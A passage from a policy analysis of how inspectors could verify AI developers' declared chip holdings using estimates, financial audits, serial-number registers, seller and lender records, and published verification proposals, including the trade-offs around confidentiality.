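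The two smallest numbers are too optimistic. CoreWeave's interval does not allow for an unusual mix of chips, which could lower the estimate by about 33,000 H100e on its own. The SpaceXAI estimate comes from known data centers, so the inspector would be comparing the declaration with a total that left out any chips in a secret one.

A company would have to omit even more chips for an inspector to reliably notice, because the estimate may be too low. If OpenAI's true holdings are at the top of its interval, the estimate is about a fifth below the true figure, and OpenAI could declare as little as 57 percent of its chips and still stay within the range. With a true fleet of 1.74 million H100e, it could hide about 750,000.

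These omissions are large compared with the number of chips a violation would require. At 30 percent of peak speed, a 90-day training run of 10²⁵ operations needs about 2,200 H100s. A run of 10²⁷ operations, the highest limit in the four proposals, needs about 217,000. OpenAI could leave out enough chips for either run without its declaration falling outside the interval.

Under a stricter rule of investigating every declaration more than 2 percent below the central estimate, the inspector would investigate nearly half of the accurate declarations. The inspector can reasonably use the method to look for omissions of several hundred thousand H100e at a large developer, or several tens of thousands at a specialist cloud company with published power figures.

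### Why audited accounts could leave out the cluster

An auditor's approval means that the accounts are free of *material* misstatement, which is an error large enough to influence a reasonable investor. The accounts may still contain smaller errors. Auditors often start with a threshold of about 5 percent of pre-tax profit and then consider whether a smaller error might matter for some other reason.

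Five percent of Meta's operating income at its early 2026 rate would be roughly $4.5 billion. Depreciation on the 32,000-H100 cluster would be $204 million a year, less than a twentieth of that. If Meta forgot to record the cluster, the auditor could miss the error, or find it and decide that the accounts didn't need correcting.

In most cases, the accounts would be accurate and complete by accounting standards, but a reader couldn't tell from them that the cluster existed. Meta would add the $1.1 billion to a servers line that already exceeded $100 billion, and no rule would require it to mention the cluster separately. A developer that rented the chips would include the cost in its cloud expenses.

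Auditors also tend to look for overstated assets, because companies are more often tempted to inflate them than to hide them. An auditor therefore typically picks equipment from the company's list and checks that it exists. An inspector looking for hidden equipment needs to start with equipment that exists and check that it is on the list.

An AI agreement could change what counts as material. Under staff guidance from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, a small misstatement can be material if it hides an unlawful transaction or affects compliance with regulations. If undeclared chips were illegal, an auditor would have to take a deliberately omitted cluster seriously even at $1.1 billion. But the guidance applies only if the accounts are wrong. A developer could record the cluster correctly in its accounts and leave it out of the declaration, which the financial auditor has no duty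 to read.

### Records that would narrow the gap

A register that lists every chip by serial number would help most, because an inspector could check it by sampling. Say a developer has 1 million GPUs and hides 32,000 of them, an omission of about 3 percent, which is far too small to see in the accounts. If the inspector has the sellers' list of serial numbers and picks 93 at random, there is a 95 percent chance that at least one belongs to the hidden cluster. The developer then has to produce that GPU or explain where it went.

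The sample is reliable only if the list it is drawn from includes every chip the developer controls. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces export controls, has some of this information for exported chips. But *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* points out that BIS records show cumulative shipments, not which chips are at a site today. BIS requires inventory logs and twice-yearly reports only from data centers with a special authorization. The paper proposes a central register of chip serial numbers and owners. To guard against fake servers, BIS could ask owners to send randomly chosen chips to an inspection office within 24 to 48 hours.

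A lender that can seize chips if a loan goes unpaid needs a list of them. Comparing that list with the one a developer gives an inspector is a good test, because a borrower has an incentive to show its lender all its equipment to support a larger loan, while a dishonest developer has an incentive to leave chips off the inspector's list. The test misses chips bought without a loan, such as a $1.1 billion cluster that Meta can buy with its own cash.

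Nvidia already estimates its sales to companies that buy through server makers, so it has much better information about its customers than its published percentages show. This information becomes less reliable as chips pass through more intermediaries. Resellers are numerous and often small, though a few large distributors supply most of them.

Nvidia also inspects some large orders. According to Epoch AI, one broker's $120 million order for a Chinese appliance company was big enough to require a visit from Nvidia staff. Epoch AI still includes the broker's 2,400 H100s in its list of alleged smuggling. Sellers' data would be most useful for directing inspectors to customers that bought far more than they declared.

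The US accounting rule ASU 2024-03 will require listed companies to divide each main expense line into categories such as employee pay and depreciation. It applies to annual reports for fiscal years that begin after December 15, 2026, so most companies will publish their first breakdowns in early 2028. Readers will then see how much of a company's research and development expense is depreciation.

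That should improve estimates of how companies divide their equipment between research and serving customers. It will not separate a language model from an advertising system if both count as research. The rule also doesn't require companies to separate chips from other depreciated assets or to give a figure for cloud rent, and it does not apply to private companies. SpaceX's prospectus was already more specific, reporting the change in GPU depreciation within research.

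In September 2026, leading US AI companies signed voluntary commitments with the White House that provide for outside auditors. How much the auditors can contribute will depend on what they are allowed to see.

An auditor who reviews only a developer's safety procedures cannot notice a missing cluster. The auditor might find it in a few weeks if they could compare Nvidia's delivery records with the developer's invoices and chip register. They would also need logs of the jobs run on each cluster to establish what the chips were running.

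### Financial records in proposals for AI agreements

Financial records play a small role in published proposals for verifying AI agreements. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, only two include financial intelligence.

Scher and Thiergart observe that AI projects are expensive and that a secret one might leave a "substantial money trail". They suggest looking at purchases of chips, raw materials and other data-center components. They rate this approach as highly feasible and think governments could implement it in less than a year, but their main recommendation is still to track the chips themselves.

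In the other, Wasil and colleagues propose that banks flag large hardware purchases and that inspectors visiting an AI developer check whether its declared projects match its financial records. This check is close to the reconciliation tested here, but inspectors would have access to internal records, which could show what each project cost. They also list obstacles: many purchases have legitimate explanations, bank secrecy laws may block access, and some countries may refuse to cooperate. They would use customs data and whistleblowers to interpret suspicious transactions.

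Baker and colleagues aim to verify projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months, which would include the 32,000-H100 cluster. They rely on security features in the chips, monitoring devices attached to them and information from staff. One of their methods resembles reconciliation but uses physical measurements instead of financial figures. The verifier uses power meters and other sensors to estimate how much computing a data center did, then checks whether the declared workloads add up to that total. Unlike financial records, this can reveal a secret workload on declared chips.

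Several later proposals cite Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), which also starts from chips and training records. Koopmanschap and Barten draw on it for three measures: tracking every new chip from the factory, re-running declared workloads, and using "proof-of-training" protocols, which let a verifier confirm what a developer ran without seeing private information.

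*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) is more optimistic about financial evidence. It calls financial and procurement intelligence "very well-suited" to finding developers that spread a training run across many small sites to avoid detection. Each site is harder to see, but someone still has to buy all the chips. The paper compares this to money laundering, where criminals split a large sum into payments too small to report and investigators look for the pattern. The paper would let the governing body audit organizations it suspected of undisclosed purchases, though it accepts that no single tool would defeat a determined state.

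The comparison with money laundering also applies to rented chips. A developer could rent 4,000 GPUs from each of eight cloud companies, and none of them would see a cluster of 32,000. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* recommends that cloud companies report each large customer's total computing twice a year and share information so that customers can't evade limits by using several providers. It rates these audits as moderately effective, but gives a low rating to checking a customer's declared use against its line of business, because a front company can claim a business that would explain heavy use.

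These proposals mostly use financial evidence to decide where to inspect. That seems right given how large the errors in chip estimates are. A gap of 500,000 H100e between a developer's declaration and its purchases would be a strong reason to inspect, but a gap of 20,000 would mean very little without serial numbers.

### Confidentiality

The most useful records would also be the ones companies least want to share. A chip register would show competitors how much computing power a developer has and when it plans to expand. Invoices would reveal discounts, which both Nvidia and its customers have reasons to keep secret. A list of sites could help thieves or saboteurs, and a government might object to giving a rival country the locations of its most important data centers. Wasil and colleagues acknowledge that financial intelligence may be "disproportionately invasive".

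One reply is to collect the information confidentially and publish only totals. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) recommends that companies track how they divide their computing power among uses, and that governments set up systems for confidential reporting, possibly in the form of industry-wide totals. Totals may be enough for the paper's purpose, which is to measure how far AI is automating AI research. But an inspector can't use an industry total to check a declaration, because it doesn't show whether one developer has left out a cluster.

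Chan and colleagues also suggest sharing sensitive figures only with auditors or key government officials, which suits verification better. Financial auditors already see contracts, prices and customer names without publishing them. An auditor could compare a seller's list of serial numbers with a developer's register and give the inspector only the serial numbers that did not match. The inspector would learn nothing about prices or, if the lists agreed, about the size of the fleet.

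Financial records are also less sensitive than much of what a fuller inspection would require. A verifier who re-runs a training job may need access to the model, its data and its code. If checking serial numbers resolved most questions about missing chips, inspectors could reserve the more intrusive methods for checking how the declared chips were used.

The remaining difficulty is trusting the auditor, whom the company usually chooses and pays. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* suggests that BIS accredit auditors for export checks, because BIS has limited enforcement resources. Accreditation might satisfy the US government, but China would have little reason to accept a US-accredited auditor's assurance about American chips, and the United States would object to a Chinese-accredited auditor for the same reason. In an international agreement, each side would probably want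 its own inspectors to choose the serial numbers and see the chips.
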